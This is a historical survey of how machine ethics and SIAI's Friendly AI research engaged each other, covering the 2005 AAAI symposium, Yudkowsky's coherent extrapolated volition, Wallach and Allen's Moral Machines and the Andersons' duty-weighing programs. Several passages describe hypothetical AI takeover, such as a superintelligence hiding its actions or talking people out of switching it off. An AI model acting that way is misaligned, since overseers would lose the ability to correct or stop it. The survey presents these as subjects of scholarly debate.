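# Machine ethics and Friendly AI, 2009–2013: how two fields with one problem dealt with each other

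## Two separate beginnings, 2000–2008

Machine ethics is the academic field that studies how to build machines that make ethically acceptable decisions themselves. Computer ethics, by contrast, concerns what people do with computers, such as hacking, copying software and invading privacy. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American non-profit, gave the name "Friendly AI" to an advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as it becomes more capable, and to the research towards building one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the early theory, co-founded the institute in 2000. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

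Researchers in machine ethics and Friendly AI both wanted machines that behave well without supervision. Between 2009 and 2013 they started to cite each other's work, and sometimes to attack it. Before that they had little contact, and they had formed very different ideas of the machine they were worried about.

### The 2005 symposium

Machine ethics took shape as a field at a symposium in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November 2005. It was one of eight symposia that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scholarly society for AI research, ran in the same hotel that weekend. Others covered eldercare and the semantic web. AAAI lists three co-chairs for the machine ethics symposium: Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford; Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut; and Chris Armen, a computer scientist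 at Trinity College.

The three had a grant of $110,631 from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and the award record, NSF's *SGER* (2005), gives their reasons for the work. They reasoned that a calculator does almost nothing of ethical importance, and that a robot on a car assembly line could do harm but has a human operator supervising it. They expected people to rely on machines more and supervise them less, so the machines' own conduct would have to be dependable. They promised two prototype programs, a website and a symposium, and hoped to clarify the field's purpose.

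AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers. Some discuss whether a robot could have moral or legal standing. Those that propose a way to build something fall into a few groups.

In *Toward Ethical Robots via Mechanized Deontic Logic*, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded a logic of obligation and permission in proof-checking software, so that a robot's action could come with a proof that the action was allowed. A year later, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello 2006) recommended formal logic as a way to preclude "doomsday scenarios of malicious robots taking over the world", so the idea of a takeover was already present in machine ethics.

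*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos 2005) was the clearest case of utilitarian calculation. It described a design for a household robot that existed only on paper. Two Bayesian networks (webs of linked probabilities) estimate a person's health and the hazards in the house. A decision network assigns a value to each possible outcome, and a Markov decision process, a standard model for planning under uncertainty, picks the course of action with the highest expected value. The person wears a sensor that transmits heart rhythm and blood pressure. In an emergency such as a heart attack, the robot calls an ambulance, hands over an aspirin and gives oxygen. It also mops the kitchen when the person is least likely to walk in and slip.

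Critics of utilitarian machines had objected that no computer can work out all the consequences of an act for everyone, for all time. Cloos replied that utilitarianism sets the standard for a right action, and that a robot may use a rougher procedure to aim at that standard. This seems a fair answer for a robot that has one user and deals with hazards such as a wet floor. It gets weaker as the machine's actions have wider effects, because more then depends on the rough procedure.

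Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on 22 short cases, each with a verdict. Jack killing Jill was labelled permissible if innocent lives were saved, but not if he made a lot of money. Wendell Wallach, a lecturer at Yale's bioethics centre, described the experiment in a talk published in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007). The network did fairly well on 38 further cases, but it could pick up a bias for or against one sex if the training cases did not pair Jack and Jill exactly. It also could not produce a principle or a reason for any of its verdicts.

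Bruce McLaren's *Lessons in Machine Ethics from the Perspective of Two Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* took a case-based approach, in which a program handles a new dilemma by comparing it with earlier ones. The organisers' prototypes combined methods. One prototype used prima facie duties, which hold unless another duty outweighs them in a particular case, and learned how much weight to give each duty.

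At the symposium, Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit distinguished between top-down and bottom-up approaches, terms that later writers used to describe this variety. A top-down approach gives a machine an explicit ethical theory or set of rules to apply, as Cloos did. A bottom-up approach lets the machine acquire moral behaviour from cases, learning or simulated evolution, as Guarini did.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

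These projects require quite different things of a machine. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, offered a way to sort them by distinguishing four kinds of ethical agent. He first published the scheme in 2006 and presented it again in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007).

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for slave boys to ride the animals. An implicit ethical agent has safety or security built into its design, as in a cash machine that checks the account and pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent works with ethical information, applying general principles to varied situations and resolving conflicts between those principles.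 Moor had to go to fiction for an example of this kind, Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, makes the same sort of judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor advised the field to aim for explicit agents, since full ones were too ambitious and implicit ones not ambitious enough. He expected modest results. A robot might do well within a limited range, such as distributing relief supplies after a hurricane, but he thought computers' lack of common sense was the most serious objection to going further. His scheme classifies machines by how they handle ethics, regardless of their power, so a hospital scheduling program and a superintelligence (a machine much more capable than any human across nearly all tasks) could fall into the same class.

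Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, deliberately left out superintelligence. They started from driverless trains, which already ran at airports and on the Copenhagen Metro, and asked whether a train's software should take account of five workers on one track and a child on the other. They wanted an artificial moral agent (AMA), a machine that takes moral considerations into account in choosing what to do. They wrote "we're not futurists" about the far future, but also said flatly that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate anyone. They argued for this mainly on the grounds that humans have always adapted to their technology, which is weak support because the technology in dispute might change faster than people can adapt.

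### Friendly AI

SIAI began with that case. Its self-published, nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) applied the term "Friendly AI" to systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and to whatever those systems might later become.

His argument for settling the goals early starts with an AI that can rewrite its own code. Such an AI can make itself more capable, and the more capable version is better at making the next improvement. It might then reach superintelligence in weeks, or even hours. Yudkowsky called this a hard takeoff, and many texts of the period call it an intelligence explosion or "the singularity". A superintelligent AI could develop technologies, above all nanotechnology, that gave it more physical power than the rest of the world. Nobody could count on switching it off or bargaining with it. Its goals would then decide what happened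 next, so the programmers would have to get them right beforehand. Safeguards that depend on the AI being slow-witted, or on its believing something false, would work only until the AI improved.

Yudkowsky was partly planning for the worst case, as engineers do. A bridge designer assumes far more traffic than anyone expects, and Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI that stays Friendly with access to nanotechnology could probably run a city's traffic as well, while the reverse might not hold. He also roughly estimated that a traffic system would affect a few million lives and a superintelligence billions, so a 0.1 per cent chance of a superintelligence should count for about as much as the certainty of a traffic system. He believed that a fast takeoff was most likely, but the bridge argument does not depend on that. He noted that the argument has a limit, because harsh enough assumptions make the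 problem impossible.

He then split the work into three problems. Content is getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is getting it to learn what is Friendly, and structure is getting it to want to learn this. He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. Because he expected programmers to make mistakes about content, he wanted an AI that would accept that its own goals might be mistaken and help to correct them. Without that, lists of prohibitions were no use. By this division, most of the work presented at the symposium four years later was on content, and some, in Guarini's network and the Andersons' duty-weighing program, was on acquisition.

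Yudkowsky still had to say what a Friendly AI should aim at, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an answer. He introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to everybody. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. It would also take into account the kind of people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, his extrapolated volition would not include the killing. The AI would model people as they develop together, since they change one another's minds, and would act only where the resulting wishes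 agree. A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky wanted to require less agreement to prevent something than to steer the world towards a specific outcome. If the wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or call a programmer.

CEV was also only a starting point, an "initial dynamic". It would first determine what procedure humanity would want instead, then be replaced by that procedure, or shut down if people wanted none.

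Yudkowsky preferred CEV to a list of principles because he thought a list would leave out most of what humans value. He represented human values as a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + …, with a term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Giving an AI ten commandments would transfer, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms. An AI that maximised those copies would disregard all the other terms, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He granted that human minds do not really run on utility functions. He also wrote that nobody outside SIAI had even tried to provide for the possibility that the programmers had chosen the wrong principles. He wrote this eighteen months before the symposium, and he did not sound as if he was looking for colleagues. He was less sure about his own scheme, and said that the technical problems might prove impossible or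 ill-defined and that he might scrap CEV within a year. SIAI published a fuller case for extrapolating values later.

### A rejected paper

The symposium's organisers did receive a paper on superintelligence, by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who belonged to neither group. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued that human societies had moved towards equality partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. Much more intelligent machines would end that rough equality. They could do every job more cheaply than people, causing unemployment near 100 per cent, and could know everyone in the world well enough to manipulate politics. But designers can choose what such machines value, and Hibbard wanted that to be the long-term life satisfaction of all humans, with priority for the least happy. He called for a public movement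 to make governments regulate the machines' design.

The organisers rejected Hibbard's paper and offered him a poster and a short abstract. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he blamed poor reviewing and made two complaints about the published programme. Every paper on implementation except Guarini's used logic, he said, and none considered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns behaviour from rewards. He considered reinforcement learning the essence of intelligence and expected a machine's learned model of the world to override any ethics its designers had written in as logic. He also found no serious discussion of large social effects such as mass unemployment. Bringsjord had raised the dangers of intelligent machines, but only to rebut them. Hibbard added that the symposium had rejected a second paper on these questions, by "a well-known writer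 on AI ethics" whom he did not name.

This account comes from the rejected author, and one part of it is too strong. Cloos's robot uses probabilities and expected value, and it is built around a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. The complaint about social effects is harder to dismiss, since Allen and colleagues set the same questions aside in print the next year. But the organizers' offer of a poster did not exclude the work entirely, and a referee could have had ordinary reasons to doubt a paper that ranged from neuroscience to international treaties.

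Hibbard and SIAI's supporters were hostile to each other, so the episode does not show that machine ethics researchers rejected SIAI either. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) attacked the institute for distrusting democratic regulation and for leaving words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, so that any rich organisation could define them to suit itself. In a 2005 paper, he answered online critics who said that a machine built to value expressions of happiness would manufacture smiling dolls. Yudkowsky's CEV paper has nearly the same example, an AI that tiles the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

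The clearest sign that anyone in machine ethics had noticed SIAI is a brief, friendly mention in Wallach's December 2006 lecture, in which he also described Guarini's network. He included Yudkowsky in a short list of "key players" who had addressed how to build moral machines, but did not go into what Yudkowsky had proposed.

### Trains and takeoffs

Both groups wrote about traffic. Allen and colleagues treated the driverless train as the frontier, a system already in service whose next version might need some ethics. Yudkowsky used a traffic controller as the easy case, and remarked that people who picture one will not give the same examples of good behaviour as people who picture a superintelligence in charge of a solar system.

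The two groups also thought about time differently. Machine ethicists worked forward in small steps from existing products. SIAI had no firm date for its machine, but Yudkowsky was concerned with the speed of the last stage of development, because a fast one would leave no time to begin work on Friendly AI then.

Institutions also kept the two fields apart. Machine ethics had a government grant, a scholarly society and peer review. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) described the field as a partnership in which AI researchers and ethicists must respect each other's expertise. SIAI published its own papers, argued on mailing lists and addressed the public directly. Its second Singularity Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, drew about 600 people, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007).

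The difference in assumed capability probably matters most, because it changes what people can learn from a mistake. When Moor considered the objection that nobody can punish a robot, he answered that people could repair it to act better in future. Yudkowsky's worst case rules that answer out, since the first version to pass human level must contain no error that people cannot undo. If Moor is right about repair, trains and household robots are a sensible place to learn how to build ethical machines, but on Yudkowsky's assumptions, working on them is good practice for a different problem from the one he describes.

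## 2009–2010: the book "Moral Machines" and SIAI's first papers on machine ethics

In November 2008 Oxford University Press published *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, a philosopher at Indiana University. Most writers date the book 2009. It was the first on how to build artificial moral agents. Within a year, three authors writing for SIAI replied in two short conference papers, arguing that the working assumptions of machine ethics would fail for machines as capable as people.

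### Machines that nobody can predict

Wallach and Allen start from how engineers build complex machines. Hundreds of people work on such a machine, often in different companies, and Allen and colleagues had pointed out in 2006 that perhaps none of these people fully understands how the assembled system will react to new inputs. The designers of a simple machine can list the situations it will meet and decide the right response to each. When a machine is too complex for its designers to do this, it has to assess its options itself.

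The book's introduction illustrates this with an imaginary Monday in July 2012. A bank's trading program calculates that it can make money by advising a quarter of its customers to buy oil futures and then selling futures short to the rest. The oil price jumps, so the software that runs New Jersey's power grid switches to coal to save money. A coal-fired generator explodes, and half the East Coast loses power. Airport security software treats the blackout as a possible terrorist attack and locks down an airport. In the confusion two planes collide near Chicago, and robotic guns on the Mexican border go to red alert and kill three Americans. Hundreds of people die, although only the generator has broken down.

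The story shows the danger better than it supports the remedy. A program with some standard of fair dealing would have rejected the bank's scheme, and the airport software might have weighed the harm of a lockdown. But the grid software only chose a cheaper fuel on a hot day. Much of the disaster came from how the programs affected one another, and it isn't obvious that moral judgement in each one would have prevented it.

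A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worried instead that the focus on autonomous machines leads people to overlook simpler ways to make machines safe. A lift is a kind of driverless train, but it needs no way to choose between killing five people and killing one, because its shaft keeps everyone off the track. Surgical robots are acceptable in medicine because a surgeon controls them throughout. Wallach and Allen did consider holding the technology back, but they expected market and political forces to drive it forward anyway.

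### Functional morality

In the simplest case, which Wallach and Allen call "operational morality", the designers and users make all the moral decisions and the machine carries them out. With "functional morality", the machine itself can assess a moral problem and respond to it. Machines may never have full human moral agency, but Wallach and Allen saw a wide range of moral abilities that machines could have without it.

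To have functional morality, a machine has to monitor what it does and adjust its behaviour to the harm it might cause or the duties it might neglect. It doesn't need an inner life. Wallach and Allen compare such a machine to a chess program, which can win a tournament even though nobody gives it credit for winning. In a 2009 review, also titled *Moral Machines*, Beavers draws attention to their idea of a "Moral Turing Test", which would judge a machine only by its moral behaviour.

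They place machines on two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to morally relevant facts. A driverless train has a fair amount of autonomy and no moral sensitivity. MedEthEx, Michael and Susan Anderson's program that advises on dilemmas in medical ethics, has some sensitivity and hardly any autonomy. Operational morality is at the low end of both axes, and functional morality is further out. Like Moor's four kinds of agent, the axes do not measure how powerful a machine is.

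### A care robot, designed two ways

In November 2008 the authors' blog described a good test case, a video from an AAAI symposium on AI in eldercare in which a small mobile robot gives a woman reminders. The robot asks if she has taken her medication, gets her to show it the empty pill box, and lectures her on how important the medicine is. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. Later, when she has company and tells the robot to go away, it says "You don't love me anymore", and the guests are delighted.

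Suppose the patient refuses a pill. A top-down designer could give the robot three duties from medical ethics: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. The refusal sets the first duty against the other two. The Andersons believed that ethicists agree about many such cases. A competent adult's refusal stands, but otherwise preventing harm and doing good matter more. That rule is easy to write down, but to apply it the robot has to determine whether the patient is competent, and perhaps also whether the pill is a vitamin or a heart drug.

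A utilitarian design replaces the duties with a calculation. The robot must estimate how each possible action would affect her health, her mood and her willingness to listen to it tomorrow, and it must finish before she leaves the room. Wallach and Allen concluded that top-down theories were "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". They also doubted that any consistent set of principles would fit people's complicated moral intuitions.

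The Andersons protested on the blog that the book had misrepresented them. Wallach and Allen had objected that the principles of medical ethics give conflicting advice. The Andersons answered that for exactly this reason they treated the principles as prima facie duties and looked for a further principle, drawn from cases on which ethicists agree, to settle the conflicts. They thought it unwise to let a machine deal with people at all where ethicists disagree.

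The Notre Dame reviewer also thought the book gave up on top-down design too soon. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had programmed a version of the principle of double effect, which, roughly, allows harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. Their program handled trolley problems and could give reasons that people understand. This is a success, but a trolley problem supplies all the relevant facts, and the care robot's main difficulty is getting them.

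A bottom-up designer writes no rule about refusals. The robot tries reminding her again, lecturing her, phoning her daughter or dropping the subject, and people reward it when they approve. What it learns depends on what counts as a reward. If the reward is an empty pill box, it will learn to nag. If the reward is laughter, the guests have just taught it to make her feel guilty. It also has to make mistakes to learn, and mistakes with heart drugs are dangerous. Wallach and Allen's main objection was that existing algorithms could not manage even the kind of learning seen in very young children, as Wallach wrote in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009). In *Moral Machines*, he and Allen added that an agent whose morals evolved in a simulation might not behave well in the physical world.

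So Wallach and Allen recommended a hybrid of the two approaches. The care robot's designers could forbid it to open a video link without the woman's consent, but let it learn how often to remind her and in what tone. Their model for the hybrid was virtue ethics, the tradition that goes back to Aristotle. A teacher can describe kindness in words, but people become kind mostly through practice. To implement the hybrid, they turned to LIDA, a computer model of human cognition that is based on the work of Bernard Baars and combines perception, emotion and decision-making.

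The robot needs emotional and social skills to get the information it reasons from. It can't apply the rule about competent adults unless it can tell irritation from confusion by reading her face and voice. It also has to understand that she may believe things it does not, such as that nobody is watching. Wallach and Allen call such abilities "supra-rational". They leave open whether a machine would need emotions or consciousness of its own.

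The Notre Dame reviewer was not convinced that human morality was the right model. The reviewer thought that people's experience of living with dogs, which can follow some rules while their owners remain responsible for them, would be more useful for the foreseeable future.

### The singularity in the last chapter

The last of the book's twelve chapters starts on page 189 with invented headlines such as "Robots March on Washington Demanding Their Civil Rights". Wallach (2010) described the chapter in a December 2008 talk. The chapter's first section is about the singularity and how to make sure that an AI at least as intelligent as people will be friendly to them. The next section is about liability and rights. Wallach and Allen are finishing a discussion of responsibility by page 204, so the singularity gets at most about fifteen of the book's 261 pages.

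They kept it short because they thought plenty of people were already writing about the far future. The chapter describes the articles on building moral decision-making into machines as very few compared with the "flood of writing addressing speculative future scenarios". The introduction repeats, almost word for word, their 2006 assurance that advanced robots will not enslave or exterminate humanity. They also concede there that nobody has worked out how seriously to take catastrophic possibilities when a technology has obvious benefits, which is hard to reconcile with such a flat assurance.

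In the same talk, Wallach listed "friendly AI", SIAI's subject, among the names of his own field, alongside "machine ethics" and "robo-ethics". He did so again in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, a 2009 editorial for the magazine *Philosophy Now*. The 2006 article had given a similar list without "friendly AI". By 2009 he had some direct contact with SIAI's circle. *Wendell Wallach on the Singulairty*, a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, announced him as a speaker at the 2007 Singularity Summit.

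But the editorial also says that futurologists' discussions "tend to indulge highly speculative possibilities", and that for the foreseeable future machine morality would mainly be about safe systems that reflect human values. Wallach had included the term "friendly AI" but left out most of the problem. Yudkowsky wanted to know how an AI's goals could stay good while it rewrote itself, and neither of the book's axes concerns that.

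Wallach came close to it once. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* he remarks that future intelligent robots might want to override their restraints, so moral tendencies should be part of a system's foundations and not an add-on. Yudkowsky had argued much the same thing in 2001. Wallach does not develop the point, and a little later treats the fear of superior robots mainly as a sign that the public distrusts science.

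Peter McCluskey noticed this in *Book review*, a short December 2009 post on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He thought the book was mostly an accurate survey but "complacent about the risks of superhuman AI". As an example, he cited an argument mentioned in the book that any AI would value humans because their diversity of ideas would help it search for new ones. McCluskey asked what would stop such an AI from tampering with people's minds to make them more diverse. This is a good objection, since the argument gives the AI a reason to preserve varied minds but not to care about their welfare.

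McCluskey also thought that Allen and Wallach had misread the Friendly AI advocates. The two had wondered whether the advocates were trying to calm fears about AI, but McCluskey had seen the advocates consistently trying to alarm AI researchers. Allen and Wallach later replied in print to the charge that they had neglected Friendly AI.

### What AI researchers thought

Mainstream AI researchers mostly shared the book's scepticism. In 2008 the president of AAAI set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, and its members met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The co-chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. One of the panel's three groups suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes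 were.

Horvitz and Selman did not explain this confidence. They reported a shared view that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be worthwhile, and some panelists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could assess its likelihood and risks. This position was more open than the headline finding suggests. About five years later, in his talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency. He said the warnings had come from outside AI and seemed too alarmist, but many researchers had since changed their minds.

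The panel asked for more work with ethicists, but Wallach and Allen noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. SIAI had no one on the panel either.

### SIAI's reply

In October 2009, Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton presented SIAI's case to philosophers of computing at the Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference at the University of Tokyo. Their two papers take up three pages each in the proceedings. Shulman was a visiting fellow at SIAI and co-wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and others. That paper describes SIAI's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

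Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, say that machine ethics typically considers agents whose abilities fall between those of current machines and those of humans. The field also assumes that people develop these agents step by step and that the agents live in a society of humans. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton accept that this describes the near future well. But the assumptions make it much easier to design a good agent, and they need not hold for an AI with abilities at or above human level. Because such an AI could have a very large impact, they wanted people to study the problem in advance.

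These assumptions make the care robot's mistakes easier to correct. As long as the robot is less capable than the people around it, the woman's daughter can see that it is nagging and switch it off. A machine that is better than people at planning and persuasion could hide what it was doing or talk her out of switching it off. Gradual development also gives the manufacturer time to make the repairs that Moor relied on, while a hard takeoff would not.

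Human society constrains the robot too. It depends on people for power and repairs, and competitors and the law limit what its maker can do. Only its own goals would restrain an agent strong enough to ignore all of them, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2001.

How much this should have worried machine ethicists in 2009 depends on how likely such an agent was, which the argument about assumptions can't establish.

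Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) respond more directly to the field's own work. Some machine ethicists had suggested consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best results, as an organising principle for artificial moral agents. Wallach, Allen and Smit had acknowledged that the wide variation among consequentialist theories was a serious challenge, and *Which consequentialism?* sets out to show how serious it was.

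They list "free variables", choices that consequentialism leaves open and on which intuitions conflict. A summary on LessWrong, the discussion site associated with SIAI, gives several examples. Someone who wants to maximise pleasure has to decide how much each experience between pleasure and pain is worth. Someone who wants to satisfy preferences has to define a preference, and to decide whether it must actually be satisfied or the person only has to feel that it is. Every utilitarian needs a way to compare and combine the welfare of different people.

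The last choice can reverse a decision. If n people have welfare u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the total is T = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ and the average is T/n. Say that a machine has to choose between two plans for a new settlement:

| Plan | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 9 | 9,000 | 9 |
| B | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 | 4 |

A machine that maximises the total picks plan B, and one that maximises the average picks plan A, though both calculate correctly. The choice of rule matters only when a machine can affect how many people there are. If the number of people is fixed, the two rules always agree, because dividing every total by the same n does not change the order. You could not tell from the behaviour of a care robot with one patient which rule its designers had chosen.

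Shulman and colleagues did not expect the versions to agree in practice when machines followed them, even though human consequentialists with different theories recommend roughly similar actions. They drew on research in moral psychology and neuroscience which suggests that people reach moral decisions mostly through unconscious intuition and then find reasons for them. Human consequentialists may agree because they share intuitions that their theories leave out, and a machine that had only the theory would lack those intuitions.

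If nine people have a welfare of 9 and a tenth has a welfare of 3, the average is 8.4. It would rise to 9 if the tenth person painlessly disappeared. A human who believes in maximising the average will look for what is missing from the theory rather than conclude that someone should kill the tenth person, but a machine that has only the formula has no reason to look for anything missing.

Shulman and colleagues therefore rejected writing an explicit moral theory into a machine, partly because they did not expect philosophers to agree on one by debate alone. They were also wary of bottom-up learning, since a machine might generalise wrongly from its examples and end up with the wrong values. They recommended that machine ethics draw on moral psychology, neuroscience and experimental philosophy. Yudkowsky had also looked to human minds for an AI's values in his proposal of coherent extrapolated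 volition.

Wallach and Allen, who doubted both pure approaches and included chapters on emotion and human cognition, had reached almost the same conclusion. The book and the paper differed more over what was wrong with top-down design. Wallach and Allen worried about people's conflicting intuitions too, but much of their case was that a machine could not gather the facts and finish the calculation in time, a difficulty that better computers would reduce. *Which consequentialism?* argues that the theory itself leaves out things people care about, so a faster computer would only carry out the incomplete theory more thoroughly.

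## 2011: the Machine Ethics volume and the dispute over whether it mattered

Cambridge University Press published *Machine Ethics* in mid-2011, almost six years after the symposium in Arlington. The editors, Anderson and Anderson, collected 31 chapters. Some had been in print for years, including the article on driverless trains by Allen, Wallach and Smit. In March 2011, contributors to LessWrong had argued about whether SIAI could learn anything from machine ethics.

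### What the volume contains

The book has five parts. Three chapters define the field, two argue that it is important, and eight raise difficulties, such as whether a machine can be a moral agent. The longest part has fourteen chapters on how to build ethical machines, with methods as varied as Asimov's laws, neural networks and Kantian ethics. The last four chapters are about the future.

The volume's contributors disagree even about the goal. Susan Anderson wanted machines that reason about ethics themselves, which Moor called explicit ethical agents, but Bruce McLaren, Helen Seville and Debora Field were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions. Anderson also thought it prudent to start with programs that only advise people. Such a program has to work out how people should treat one another, but a machine that acts on its own must also work out whether its own interests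 count, which she expected to be very hard to settle.

In their introduction, Anderson and Anderson tell ethicists that a program leaves no room for vagueness. The project depends on a belief, "or hope", that ethics can be made computable. Their simplest evidence is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, who thought of ethics as moral arithmetic. With Chris Armen, the Andersons had turned it into a sum over everyone whom an action affects:

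total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

Intensity runs from −2 to 2. If an action has a 0.5 chance of giving one person strong pleasure for three days and is certain to cause another person mild displeasure for two days, its total is (2 × 3 × 0.5) + (−1 × 2 × 1) = 1. The program calculates this total for every available action and picks the action with the highest one.

The Andersons did not want to build on this theory, because it can justify sacrificing one person to benefit others and ignores what people deserve. They used it to show that a plausible theory of ethics is computable in principle, and it does show that if somebody supplies the numbers. The Andersons treated supplying them as a separate problem.

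### Learning a rule from cases

The Andersons preferred prima facie duties. They settled conflicts between the duties by having a program learn a rule from cases on which ethicists agree.

They tried it on one medical dilemma, in which a patient refuses the treatment a health worker recommends. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm) and beneficence (doing good). Each action gets a whole number for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

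Suppose that a patient refuses an antibiotic partly out of an irrational fear, and will come to some harm without it. The Andersons do not count such a refusal as fully autonomous. On their scale, the case might look like this:

| Duty | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Beneficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The right answers came from Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's 1989 book on medical decisions. The Andersons assumed that bioethicists agree with them.

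The program used inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, to learn when one action "supersedes" another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. It started from the most general rule, that every action supersedes every other, which covers all the correct examples but also all the incorrect ones. It then added and tightened conditions until the rule covered every correct example and no incorrect one. Each condition sets a minimum for the differences in the last column. For instance, trying again might supersede accepting the refusal if the difference for nonmaleficence is at least 1 and the difference for autonomy is at least −2. The antibiotic case meets both conditions. It would fail the second if the refusal were fully autonomous, because accepting it would then score +2 for autonomy and the difference would be −3.

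The dilemma has only 18 possible cases. The Andersons gave the program four of them, plus the same four with the actions swapped as examples of wrong answers. The rule it found gave the right answer in the other 14. Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would do any harm or would forgo a great deal of good.

As far as the Andersons knew, nobody had stated this principle before. It has an advantage over Guarini's neural network, which gave verdicts without reasons, because a machine can cite the principle to the patient. But a perfect score on 14 cases is modest evidence, since they are all variations on one choice and a person could quickly have written down all 18 answers.

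### The reminder robot

*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson 2010), an article in *Scientific American*, describes a robot that acts on a rule of this kind. The Andersons programmed Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to bring a patient her medicine, talk to her, and email an overseer, usually a doctor, if she would not take it.

The doctor enters when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm would take. The doctor also enters the most good the medicine could do and how long before that benefit is lost. Nao uses these values to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty as time passes. If the greatest harm counts as 2 and takes four hours, and the harm rises evenly, it reaches 1 after two hours. Nao reminds the patient once reminding is preferable to staying silent. It emails the doctor only when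 the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit, so it probably wouldn't email about a missed vitamin.

The article's rule is simpler than the one from the 18 cases. The robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The rule drops the condition about autonomy, although the Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult. The doctor enters nothing about the patient's reasons for refusing, so the robot treats a considered refusal the same as one made in a moment of confusion.

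People also supply nearly everything else. They choose the duties and the scale, and decide which answers are right. The learning also ends before the robot meets a patient, because the designers write the finished rule into its program. In *The Future of Moral Machines* and the online discussion that followed in late 2011, Allen called the method interesting but had doubts about the Andersons' idea of an ethical expert and about how little of each dilemma their numbers describe. In the same discussion, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy questioned whether machines should follow moral principles at all. He argued that what is right in one situation can be wrong in another that differs very slightly, and that no rule determines how such differences change what is right.

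The Andersons' partial answer was to keep machines out of areas where ethicists disagree. For a robot that hands out pills, this is sensible.

### Hall and Dietrich on machines beyond human ability

Two of the volume's authors looked much further ahead. J. Storrs Hall contributed two chapters, the first of which was more than ten years old. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) expected computers to become as intelligent as people and soon much more intelligent. He advised against instructions that simply force machines to treat humans as a special case, since a smarter machine would find the loopholes. Yudkowsky rejected lists of prohibitions for a similar reason in 2001.

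Hall wanted to give machines a conscience modelled on the human one. He compared moral codes to grammars. People are born with a capacity to learn a code, and their culture provides it. Over time, the codes that help societies prosper tend to spread, so a code can contain lessons about long-term effects that none of its followers has worked out. Hall thought that intelligent machines would see the use of a conscience and thank people for it instead of trying to get round it. He concluded that people have a duty to build machines that are morally better than themselves.

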